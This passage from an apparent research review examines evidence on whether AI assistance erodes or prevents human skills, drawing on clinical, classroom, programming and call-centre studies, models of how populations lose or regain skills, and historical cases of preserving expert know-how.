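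Okumura's group in Japan, whose work Pedersen and colleagues summarise, followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced the software. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas improved. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal". But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look doubtful, at least while they keep doing the examinations themselves.

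### Students with an open chatbot and a guided one

Never-skilling is easier to study, because researchers can give AI to some beginners and withhold it from others. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of this kind with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey. The trial took place during mathematics lessons that covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum in three grades.

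According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, one group of students practised with a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used a tutor built on the same model, with instructions that drew on input from teachers and told it to give hints instead of answers. The remaining students had only traditional resources such as their textbooks. All three groups later took a test without AI.

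Students with the open chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than students without AI, and those with the guided tutor solved 127 per cent more. On the test, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had practised without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as those students.

Bastani and colleagues think students used the open chatbot as a "crutch", and the guided group's result supports this. Both groups had the same underlying model, so the way it responded must have made the difference. The guided tutor's result is only partly encouraging for anyone hoping that AI will keep people skilled. The tutor prevented the harm, but its students more than doubled their practice scores and still learned no more than students with a textbook. KQED, an American public broadcaster, made the same comparison in *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant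 Do Worse on Tests*.

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both AI groups were far ahead. An employer who judges trainees by what they produce with AI could make the same mistake for years, because the trainees' daily work wouldn't show what they can't do alone.

The trial tested one early chatbot in one subject, and the teenage students may not have cared much about the practice problems. It measured a failure to learn particular topics, so it does not show that AI makes students worse at mathematics they already know.

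### Programmers learning something new

Adults who want to learn a skill for their work might be more careful. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They randomly split them into two groups of 26 and gave each person up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

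The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Shen and Tamkin give this as 17 per cent, but 4.15 is about 15 per cent of 27. They found no significant difference in speed, although everyone with AI finished both tasks and four people without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from having to fix them. People need the same debugging skill to check code that an AI has written. If they don't develop it, they become less able to do the work themselves and to notice when they should take it back from the AI.

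Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, described the participants as mostly junior engineers, but more than half had been programming for seven years or more. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. So experienced workers can also miss out on learning when their trade changes and AI handles the new part for them.

By watching screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use.

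| What they did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions in the first task, then left the second to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
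| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The differences between patterns of use don't show that anyone can avoid the loss by asking for explanations, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able from the start. The groups for each pattern are also tiny, and the highest score in the table comes from a group of two. The comparison between the randomised groups is much stronger evidence.

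Shen and Tamkin's study may also understate the loss of skill at work today. Participants used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o and had to stop and write their questions, which sometimes made them think about the problem. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents that do the whole job without such questions.

It may be hard to keep people practising without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about 35 per cent of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after more explicit warnings, about 25 per cent still did. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and record screens. A hospital or firm that schedules practice without AI might need to take similar steps.

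### Giving up sooner

People can also lose the willingness to persist at a difficult task they are able to do. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online.

In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had a GPT-5 chatbot for the first 12. The chatbot had every problem and solution in advance, so a participant could get the solution by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and participants did the last three problems alone. The other group had no help on any problem. Everyone could skip problems, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. On the last three, the AI group solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the other group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per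 cent.

Part of that difference arose because the researchers removed people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by asking the chatbot. The AI group therefore kept more of its weakest members. Liu and colleagues point this out, and in the second experiment they decided whom to remove using a short test that everyone took beforehand without help.

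The gap then shrank from 17 percentage points to six, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of the final problems and the other group 77 per cent. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10 per cent against 7, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76 per cent of the final questions correctly and skipped 8 per cent, while the other group answered 89 per cent correctly and skipped 1 per cent. All three experiments point to lower persistence in the AI group, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for lower scores.

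In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group reported using the chatbot mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, against 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints. People who reported ignoring the chatbot solved 89 per cent, more than the group that never had one. Since both groups worked without help, those who ignored the chatbot were probably better or more motivated to begin with, although the short test beforehand had not detected a difference. The people who asked for answers may also have differed from the start, which could explain part of their lower score.

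Cheating could have affected the results too. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help, but they describe no screen recordings like those Shen and Tamkin needed. Anyone in the group without AI who secretly opened a chatbot at the start could have kept using it to the end, while people in the AI group had just lost theirs. But participants earned the same payment whatever they scored, so they had little reason to cheat.

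People don't forget how to work with fractions in fifteen minutes, so these experiments did not measure deskilling in the usual sense. The people without AI had more practice just before the final problems, which may explain much of their advantage. Liu and colleagues also think that people who have just received answers in seconds may feel that working one out is unreasonably slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out that they could have solved it.

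If that feeling lasts, it could make people less likely to go back to doing the work themselves even where they still have the skill, because they would have to choose work that now seems needlessly hard. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The participants also had no reason to persist with three fraction problems for a few dollars, whereas a nurse caring for a patient would have a very good one.

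### Call-centre workers during an outage

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a case in which people could still do what AI had helped them do after it was taken away. They studied more than 5,000 customer support agents for a software company, most of them in the Philippines. From late 2020, some agents got an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers and links to technical documents, which the agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more chats per hour. The least skilled agents improved by more than a third, while the most skilled got no faster and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

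The assistant occasionally went down without warning, leaving agents to work without it and with no time to prepare. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), cites these outages as evidence against the idea that the system had deskilled the workforce. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, reports that agents remained more productive during outages than they had been before they got the assistant. The gains were largest among those who had used it longest and followed its suggestions most closely.

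This result differs from those of the experiments with students and programmers, in which the people who relied most on AI did worst, but the work was also different. Support agents answer similar questions repeatedly, so they can reuse a good reply, whereas a student who copies the solution to one equation doesn't get the answer to the next. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, and its suggestions showed newcomers what those agents would say.

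The agents also stayed involved in every conversation. They read the customer's problem, decided whether the suggestion fitted it, and had to answer alone when the assistant had too little data to suggest anything. In this way, they were more like the programmers who asked for explanations than those who handed over the task.

The outage data cover only how fast agents worked over short periods, and an agent who had memorised good phrases could do well without understanding the product. Agents also get faster by staying in the job, although the main estimates allow for this. The result is still the best evidence here that using AI can leave workers more skilled. It applies mainly to beginners with a steady supply of routine cases. Experts gained little, and if the company stopped hiring because the assistant could answer customers itself, there would be no beginners to learn from it.

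Other office work has not shown the same lasting benefit. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not once it was taken away. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". The consultants had not been deskilled, since they couldn't do the work beforehand, but months of good output could have persuaded their managers that they had learned it.

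### What people report about their own skills

Surveys are a cheaper way to study whether AI weakens skills, but they record only what people believe or choose to report. Shen and Tamkin mention two from 2025. In one, by Gerlich, frequent AI users had worse critical thinking and relied more on tools to think for them. In the other, by Lee and colleagues, office workers reported less mental effort when they used generative AI. Neither shows that AI caused a loss of skill. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, and useful tools are often meant to reduce effort.

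The experiments suggest how far to trust such reports. People seem to describe what they did fairly accurately. Of the 37 participants in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues who reported not using the chatbot, about 84 per cent had sent it no messages. People are less accurate about their own skill. The programmers with AI correctly reported that they had learned less, but they found the quiz about as difficult as the other group did, even though they scored much lower. Someone who answers a survey without having taken a test has even less evidence of their skill, so a reported loss could be larger or smaller than the real one.

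### Whether the skill comes back

The studies differ in how long people used AI and when they had to work without it, which limits what each can show about recovery.

| Study | Time with AI | Tested without AI | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | About three months, on some days | On other days in the same months | Deskilling |
| Pedersen and colleagues, doctors | About 100 examinations or more | Over the months after AI was gone | Deskilling in experienced doctors; lasting gains in newer ones |
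| Bastani and colleagues, school students | Part of a mathematics course | On a later test | Never-skilling |
| Shen and Tamkin, programmers | Up to 35 minutes | Straight afterwards | Never-skilling |
| Liu and colleagues, online participants | 10 to 15 minutes | Straight afterwards | Reduced effort and missed practice |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, support agents | Months | During outages | Gains kept, or deskilling |

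None of these studies first measured a loss and then followed the same people until they recovered. The Norwegian study came closest, because its doctors kept working for months after the software was removed, but it had not first measured a loss. It also averaged each doctor's results over the whole last phase, so a doctor who did badly for two weeks and then recovered would look much the same as one who had never declined.

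There is a little evidence that never-skilling can last. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done their coursework with AI still performed worse later than those who had not. That is unsurprising, since people rarely learn a subject without studying it further. A fairer test would give the students who fell behind the same practice as the others and measure how quickly they caught up.

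Budzyń and colleagues have asked for randomised crossover trials, which would help separate the effect of AI from changes in patients. Half of a group of doctors would use the software for, say, six months while the other half worked without it, and then they would swap. If unaided detection fell in both groups at the same time, the patients had probably changed. If it fell only among the doctors using the software, the software was the likely cause, and their results after the swap would show how long they took to recover.

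Even that trial would cover only a partial handover, because the doctors would still hold the camera and decide what to remove. In these studies, the four programmers who let AI write all their code and the online participants who asked mainly for answers came closest to handing over a whole task, but they did so for less than an hour. The call-centre agents used AI for months with no measurable loss, while still doing the job themselves.

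## Models of when a population can return

The trials followed people for minutes or months, so they can't show whether a whole profession or society that had come to rely on AI would go back to working without it. A few researchers have studied this with mathematical models, which can simulate a population over any length of time. The results depend on the rules their builders chose. These models are better at showing which quantities matter than at predicting dates.

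### Losing a skill over generations

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Seven thousand years ago, people at Rocky Cape in Tasmania left behind one bone tool for every three stone ones. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to fifteen, and soon afterwards bone tools disappeared from the record. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more.

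The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, suggested that isolation caused these losses by leaving too few people to learn from one another. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most end up worse than their teacher, because they can't see everything she does or why she does it. A few end up better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. Average skill changes from one generation to the next by

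change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far the typical learner falls short of the teacher, β is how widely learners' results vary, N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. The 0.577 comes from Henrich's assumption that learners' results follow a bell curve with a longer tail at the top.

Suppose α is 7 and β is 1. The typical learner then falls short of the teacher by 7, but a few lucky results reduce the average shortfall to 6.42. The best of 1,000 learners will usually be about 6.91 above the group's average, and so about 0.5 above the teacher. When the next generation copies her, average skill rises by about 0.5 per generation. The best of 500 learners is only about 6.21 above average, so skill falls by about 0.2 per generation. The threshold between decline and growth is about 616 learners.

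| Learners | Change per generation, easier skill (α = 7) | Change per generation, harder skill (α = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.21 | −1.21 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

If the number of learners dropped from 4,000 to 1,000, people would keep improving at the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one. Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania, where he estimates there were 800 to 1,000 learners. The islanders' stone tools improved slightly while their bone tools disappeared.

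In the model, this kind of loss is reversible because skill starts to rise again as soon as there are enough learners. After ten generations with 500 learners, the easier skill would be about 2.1 units lower. If the number then rose to 1,000, people would regain the lost skill in a little over four generations, or roughly a century.

### Whether numbers matter that much

In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read argued, against Henrich, that the islanders' tools were adequate for what they did, and that they more likely dropped some skills because they had changed their technology or their way of getting food. He also pointed to small populations that kept very complex technologies. Henrich published a reply to this objection, according to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*. If Read is right, Tasmania is a closer parallel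 to AI than Henrich's account suggests, because the islanders would have stopped practising skills they no longer needed, as people would if machines did the work.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected to the rule that everyone copies the best person. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations where learners copy only their parents, or whatever most people do, larger populations are no more skilled than small ones. Henrich had tried to address this by letting some learners copy their parents, and found the same threshold. But his formula for that case implies that these children match their parents' skill on average. If half of all learners copied their parents and lost as much in copying as everyone else, the best person would have to be twice as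 far above average to keep skill from falling.

Vaesen and colleagues add that a population with worse teachers can make up for it by practising more, which the formula leaves out. Even so, the two sides are closer than that dispute suggests, because Vaesen and Collard had both earlier published results in favour of the idea. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, concluded that Henrich's model "largely withstands" changes to its assumptions. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more varied and more complex tools. Part of the disagreement is about what "complex" means. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much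 less if complexity is defined by how heavily a tool's parts depend on each other, instead of by how hard the tool is to copy.

Laboratory experiments have also given mixed results. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Derex and colleagues in which members of larger groups made better virtual fishing nets and arrowheads. In another, people who could learn from more demonstrators better maintained their skill at tying knots and editing images. Fay and colleagues had 543 students make paper planes in chains of eight generations, in which each student studied one, two or four planes from the generation before. By the end, planes flew about 1.2 metres further in the chains where students studied one plane, but did not improve in the chains where they studied two or four.

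The larger groups produced more varied planes, and their best early planes flew further. But their members copied less accurately, perhaps because they had too many planes to keep in mind. In the experiments that favoured larger groups, people could pick out the most successful demonstrator and ignore the others, but Fay and colleagues gave their students no such choice. Having more learners may therefore help only when they can tell who is skilled. That could become harder if experts and beginners both submit work done by AI.

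### Fewer beginners

In a modern profession, N is roughly the number of beginners who can seek out its best practitioners. AI could reduce N before any experienced worker loses a job, because firms may stop hiring beginners once AI does the simple tasks that beginners learn from. If a profession went from training 1,000 people per generation to training 500, the easier skill in the table would go from improving slowly to declining slowly.

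The decline would be very slow, at about a sixth of a standard deviation of learners' results per generation, whereas Tatel predicted that accuracy would fall by more than one standard deviation after a year without practice. The two figures measure different things, but the difference in speed is large enough that a profession that halves its intake has much longer to notice the decline than one that stops recruiting.

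AI may have more effect on the other two quantities, α and β. In the Turkish school trial, students who practised with an open chatbot learned less than students who did the exercises alone. If training with AI raised α from 7 to 8, a profession would need about 1,670 learners to hold its level instead of 616. People who learned from the same AI might also come to work in similar ways, which would lower β. Skill rises only because a few learners do unusually well, so with α at 7, a fall in β from 1 to 0.9 would raise the threshold to about 1,340.

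Estimating N from employment figures for young workers requires knowing why hiring fell. Firms also hire fewer beginners in a recession, but they resume when business recovers. If hiring fell because AI could do the work, they would have no reason to resume after a recovery. The two causes can occur together and look the same in the figures for several years, so a fall in entry-level hiring would be weak evidence of lasting loss.

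### Why dependent people don't go back

Henrich treats the number of learners as outside a population's control, like a rise in sea level. With AI, people choose whether to keep practising, based partly on how others are doing. The Oxford mathematician Renaud Lambiotte (2026) models this choice in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. Everyone in the model does the same task, either alone or with AI, and can switch between the two.

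Someone who works alone earns an amount equal to her skill, which runs from 0 to 1. Someone who uses AI earns b, whatever her skill. Time runs in units of the average interval between one occasion when a person reconsiders her choice and the next. In the base case, skill changes at these rates:

working alone: 0.2 × (1 − skill), upwards

using AI: 0.2 × skill, downwards

An expert who switches to AI keeps 82 per cent of her skill after one interval and 37 per cent after five. Someone with no skill who starts working alone reaches 18 per cent after one interval and 63 per cent after five.

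When a person reconsiders, she looks at one other person at random. If only one of them uses AI, she copies him with a probability of 0.5 + 0.4 × (his earnings − hers). If b is 0.6, an expert who meets an AI user switches to AI with a probability of 34 per cent, and an AI user who meets an expert gives up AI with a probability of 66 per cent. People therefore often copy someone who earns less. An AI user who copies an expert earns only what her own skill allows, which may be close to nothing.

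If everyone starts as an expert, the first AI users earn b while everyone around them earns 1, so AI spreads only if b is above 1. The rate of skill loss doesn't affect this condition, because nobody has lost any skill yet.

Returning is harder. Suppose everyone uses AI and has lost all skill, and one person starts to work alone. At first she earns nothing. Nearly everyone she meets uses AI, and she copies them about half the time, so she gives up after about two intervals on average. Anyone who copies her in the meantime also starts with no skill. Lambiotte showed that working alone spreads only if her average skill before she gives up is greater than b. If skill did not affect who gave up, that average would be 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. In his model the least skilled give up first, which raises the average to 0.32.

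He checked this by simulating 10,000 AI users, of whom 20 began working alone. Their chance of setting off a general return dropped to zero as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

When b is between 0.32 and 1, a population can settle into either state. If b is 0.6, experts would not take up AI, but people who already depended on it would keep using it, each earning 0.6 when all could earn 1. If AI did the work better than any expert, b would be above 1, and in this model people would never go back by copying one another, however quickly they could relearn. This case is more relevant to a general handover, since people would be unlikely to hand over most work to AI that did it badly.

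### Relearning and forgetting do different things

The return threshold depends on how fast people relearn. If they relearn twice as fast as in the base case, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so they would return to doing the work themselves while AI was still worth about half as much as an expert. How fast AI users lose skill does not affect the threshold, because the first person to return starts with no skill however quickly she lost it.

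Forgetting matters earlier, while the population still includes both people who use AI and people who don't. Lambiotte calculated how many AI users it takes to tip the population towards everyone using AI when b is 0.6 and people's skills have had time to adjust to their choices. He also calculated how long a temporary advantage has to last to leave people dependent.

| How fast AI users lose skill | Share of AI users that tips the population | Temporary advantage that locks it in |
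|---|---|---|
| Half the base speed | 71% | 21 intervals |
| Base speed | 59% | 16 intervals |
| Twice the base speed | 48% | 13 intervals |

The studies of savings found that former practitioners relearn faster than beginners learn, so a population's return threshold should fall as its former practitioners retire. If former practitioners relearned at twice the base speed and newcomers learned at the base speed, people could return at any b below 0.49 in the early years but only below 0.32 a generation later. Lambiotte did not model this because nobody in his population ages.

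### Who still has the skill

In Lambiotte's model, two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 700 people use AI and 300 work alone, and that 600 of the 1,000 are experts and the rest have no skill. If the experts are all 300 people who work alone and 300 of the AI users, the whole population goes back to working alone. If they are 90 of the people who work alone and 510 of the AI users, everybody ends up using AI. These outcomes follow from the boundary that Lambiotte fitted to his simulations, with b at 0.6.

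People copy what they can see. An expert who works without AI earns a lot, and others notice. An expert who uses AI earns the same as any other AI user, so nobody copies her skill until she stops using AI, and her skill shrinks in the meantime.

At the fitted boundary, an expert who works alone counts for about three times as much as one who uses AI. On that boundary, the share of experts among people who work alone is about 1.13 − 0.80 × the share of experts among AI users. One more expert who works alone raises the first share by 1/300. One more who uses AI raises the second by 1/700, which is equivalent to raising the first by 0.80/700. The ratio of 1/300 to 0.80/700 is about 2.9. It is about 2.5 if AI users lose their skill half as fast, and about 5 if they lose it twice as fast.

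Average skill is therefore a poor guide to whether people can go back. In simulations that started with 70 per cent of people using AI, it predicted the outcome correctly in 86 per cent of runs, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 71 per cent. Predictions based on the average skill of each group, and on how much skill varied among people working alone, were right in 97 per cent. The variation matters because the least skilled of those working alone are the first to take up AI, which leaves a more skilled group behind.

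Most of the trials of AI assistance tested how well AI users work without it. On this model, researchers would also need to know how many non-users remain and how skilled they are. A hospital that gave the software to its best doctors but not its trainees might have a respectable average level of skill and still be unable to return to working without it.

### How a temporary advantage can last

To study change over time, Lambiotte added exploration, which means that one time in fifty, a person reconsidering whether to use AI chooses at random. Without exploration, a population of only experts would never adopt AI, because there would be no AI users to copy. Exploration also makes each state easier to leave, so the range of b in which a population can get stuck narrows to between 0.48 and 0.82.

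He started with a population in which few people used AI and b was 0.6. He raised b to 1.2, as a period of low prices might do, and then put it back to 0.6. When b stayed at 1.2 for 15 intervals, every simulated population returned to working mostly alone. After 16 intervals, 30 per cent stayed with AI, and after 17 or more, all of them did. By then most people had lost so much skill that switching back would not have benefited them, even though AI was again worth less than expert work.

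The switch is this sudden because AI use must first spread from a small minority, and the new users must then lose their skill. When exploration was rarer, at one reconsideration in 200, the critical length rose to about 24 intervals and varied more, because AI use took longer to start spreading.

Lambiotte suggests that if people reconsider about once a week, 16 intervals would be roughly four months. At that pace, AI users in the model would lose half their skill in three and a half weeks, whereas Tatel and Ackerman found that people took about six and a half months to lose half of the accuracy they had gained from training. For skill to fade that slowly in the model, with the same ratio between the speeds of skill loss and reconsidering, people would have to reconsider about every eight weeks, and a temporary advantage would have to last around two and a half years. This conversion is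 rough because Tatel and Ackerman's volunteers were mostly beginners and their data don't follow the model's curve.

He did not fit the model to data on real workers, and he says that the exact thresholds change if people follow a different rule for copying one another, although the general pattern remains. The people in the model are identical, are equally likely to meet anyone else, and consider only present earnings, so nobody accepts a few months of poor work for the sake of a later gain. The model also has no employers, schools, professional bodies or governments. A real employer could keep someone working alone long after she would have given up. This matters because, in the version without exploration, the return threshold would rise from about 0.3 to about 0.8 if people stuck with each choice ten times as long.

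Other simplifications make return look easier than it would be. They assume that anyone who works alone moves towards full skill through practice, even if no expert is left to teach her. They also leave out her need for a workshop and suppliers, and the need for beginners to replace her. In Henrich's model, by contrast, the best available teacher limits what learners can reach, so a generation without experts would be aiming at a lower standard. The thresholds are probably too pessimistic for the first few years in a society that plans ahead, and too optimistic once the people who did the work have gone.

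### Whether skill falls all the way

A separate group reached similar conclusions at about the same time. In the model of Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, people also switch by copying others, but AI users' skill falls towards a lowest level that may be above zero. AI also pays less as more people use it, because their work becomes more alike and loses value. In their simplest version, a population can get stuck only if

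(1 − η) ÷ (1 + ρ) − c > 8m

where full skill counts as 1 and η is the lowest level to which skill falls. The ratio ρ compares how fast skill changes with how often people switch, c is the amount that AI's payoff drops if everyone uses it, and m is the rate of random switching. The first term is the pull towards AI as skill fades, and c is the push away from it as AI work becomes common.

When Frigerio and colleagues assumed everyone had the population's average skill, AI's basic payoff had to reach about 0.92 before a population of experts adopted it, then fall to about 0.33 before they gave it up. When they followed each person's skill separately, and skill changed about as fast as people switched, the two thresholds were about 0.96 and 0.79. Return became much easier because people who went on working alone kept their skill while the average fell. This agrees with Lambiotte's finding that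 experts who work alone count for more. The drawback is that skill can become unequal. With 40 per cent of people using AI and average skill at 0.6, almost everyone is near 0.6 if people switch often, but if they rarely switch, the population splits into experts and people with hardly any skill.

The result also depends heavily on η, the lowest level to which skill falls. With the values used in the second calculation, the formula implies that a population can't get stuck if AI users keep about 47 per cent of full skill or more, however long they use AI. Lambiotte is less hopeful about tools that keep their users involved. He expects them to slow the loss of skill, so that a population would take longer to get locked in but the return threshold would stay the same. The two results conflict only because he assumed that skill eventually falls to zero. An AI tutor that delays the loss would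 only postpone lock-in, while one that stops the loss halfway could keep return possible for as long as people used it.

The factory records favour a lowest level above zero, but nobody has measured how much skill an expert keeps while using AI every day.

Frigerio and colleagues also found that more varied AI output would make return harder. If AI work is all alike, people who work without it have something distinctive to sell, and this limits how far AI use spreads. When the researchers cut the sameness of AI output by more than half, the payoff at which people adopted AI fell only from 0.96 to 0.95, but the payoff at which they gave it up fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They don't conclude that AI output should be monotonous, since more variety would probably also make it more valuable. But the result does mean that one natural limit on dependence weakens as AI improves.

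### When nobody adds to what everyone knows

In both of these models, people lose their own skills and could regain them by practice. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, is instead about knowledge that a whole community holds. It divides the knowledge a person needs for a good decision into general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of her own situation. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which issued the paper, gives the example of an investor. She needs to know how shares differ from government bonds and how the economy is doing, but also how long she can wait for her money and how much risk she can stand.

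Each kind of knowledge is worth more to a person who also has the other. People usually gain both through the same effort, which also adds what Acemoglu and colleagues call a "thin" signal to the common stock of knowledge. Because most of the benefit of that signal goes to others, nobody takes it fully into account when deciding how hard to study.

AI that gives good personal advice replaces the learning that people did for themselves, so they study less and the shared stock of general knowledge stops growing. If people cut their effort sharply when advice improves, and the advice is accurate enough, the economy can reach a state in which general knowledge eventually vanishes even though everyone still gets good advice. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that more accurate AI makes people better off only up to a point. Better ways of pooling what people have learned always help and make a collapse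 less likely.

Acemoglu and colleagues note that their working paper had not been peer reviewed, and critics have attacked several of its assumptions. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, points out that nobody has measured how much people cut their effort when AI advice improves, although the collapse in the model depends on it. He also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge itself. That objection is strong if the concern is whether the knowledge exists anywhere, but weaker if the concern is whether people could do without AI, because people would still depend on AI for general knowledge that only AI systems add to and understand.

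The commentator Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and don't overlap. In a real society, older people who learned before AI could teach younger people who had not. Robbins thinks that including overlapping generations would change the paper's main results about stability. The overlap would at least slow a collapse, but if the young never learned what the old knew, it would only postpone the loss by one generation.

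According to the Stone Center, Acemoglu and his colleagues say return would require a temporary ban on AI agents, long enough to rebuild public knowledge above the tipping point, and then a permanent cap on how accurate the AI may be. In Lambiotte's model, too, a temporary ban may not be enough. If a ban restored everyone's skill and AI then came back at a payoff above 1, people would take it up again and lose their skill a second time. A ban alone would restore the old state only if AI were worth less than expert work when the ban ended. Kallel thinks the proposed remedy is politically infeasible. A government would have to persuade people to accept worse advice permanently, for the sake of knowledge that most of them would not notice losing.

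## What documents and rehearsal can preserve

If no experts remained to teach a skill, beginners would depend on whatever the experts had left behind. People who expect to hand work over to AI could prepare by recording experts' knowledge before the experts retire, or by having some people keep practicing the work periodically. Weapons laboratories, a Native American tribe, a Japanese shrine, a navy and the airlines have tried one or the other, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

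### Copying a laser from the journals

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which used gas at atmospheric pressure and was more powerful than earlier gas lasers. At that pressure an electric current tends to jump through the gas as a single arc instead of spreading evenly. The laboratory prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to form.

The laser was a good test of written instructions. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, someone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days, and a copy either produced a beam or didn't. The inventors had published an article on it, and other scientists soon published a steady stream of papers citing it.

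In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. In 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Those that succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. In four of the 12 transfers of know-how he traced, someone went to work at the other laboratory for a time. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser.

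In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that people building a laser from the articles had missed that the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. A longer wire has more inductance, which slows a sudden rise in current. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are, so someone with only the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

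The instruction "keep this wire short" would have fitted in the margin of the diagram. In Collins's later terms it was relational knowledge, which is tacit only because nobody thought to pass it on. But the builders often couldn't have passed it on, because they did not fully understand their own lasers. Some visitors also got bad advice. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and a British group found the electrodes impossible to machine. Another British group filed theirs roughly by hand and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

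The study is weaker evidence about what documents could do if they were written to teach. Scientists wrote the early articles mainly to claim credit, and one of the Canadians told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Some laboratories were as guarded with visitors, answering questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. Collins noted one later article with far more detail, including scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university group began following it by phoning the scientists who wrote it to check the tolerances. Collins published before anyone knew whether the group had succeeded.

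Collins also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and he thought his example probably suited his argument unusually well. Years later he studied physicists who had struggled to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he again stressed personal contact but suggested that a small addition to the usual experimental report would help others reproduce a result. So documents written to teach should do better than the laser articles did, though neither study shows how much better.

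### Filming the weapons experts

The American weapons laboratories set out to make documents of this kind in response to budget cuts, the end of nuclear testing and the age of their staff, according to a summary on the Nuclear Weapon Archive. In the summer of 1994, Sandia became the first of the three laboratories to run a large, formal programme of filmed interviews, the Knowledge Preservation Project. Sandia National Laboratories' *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge* gives an early total of about 50 engineers and 350 hours of tape. The project aimed to record what engineers had told one another but never written down, which fairly describes relational knowledge.

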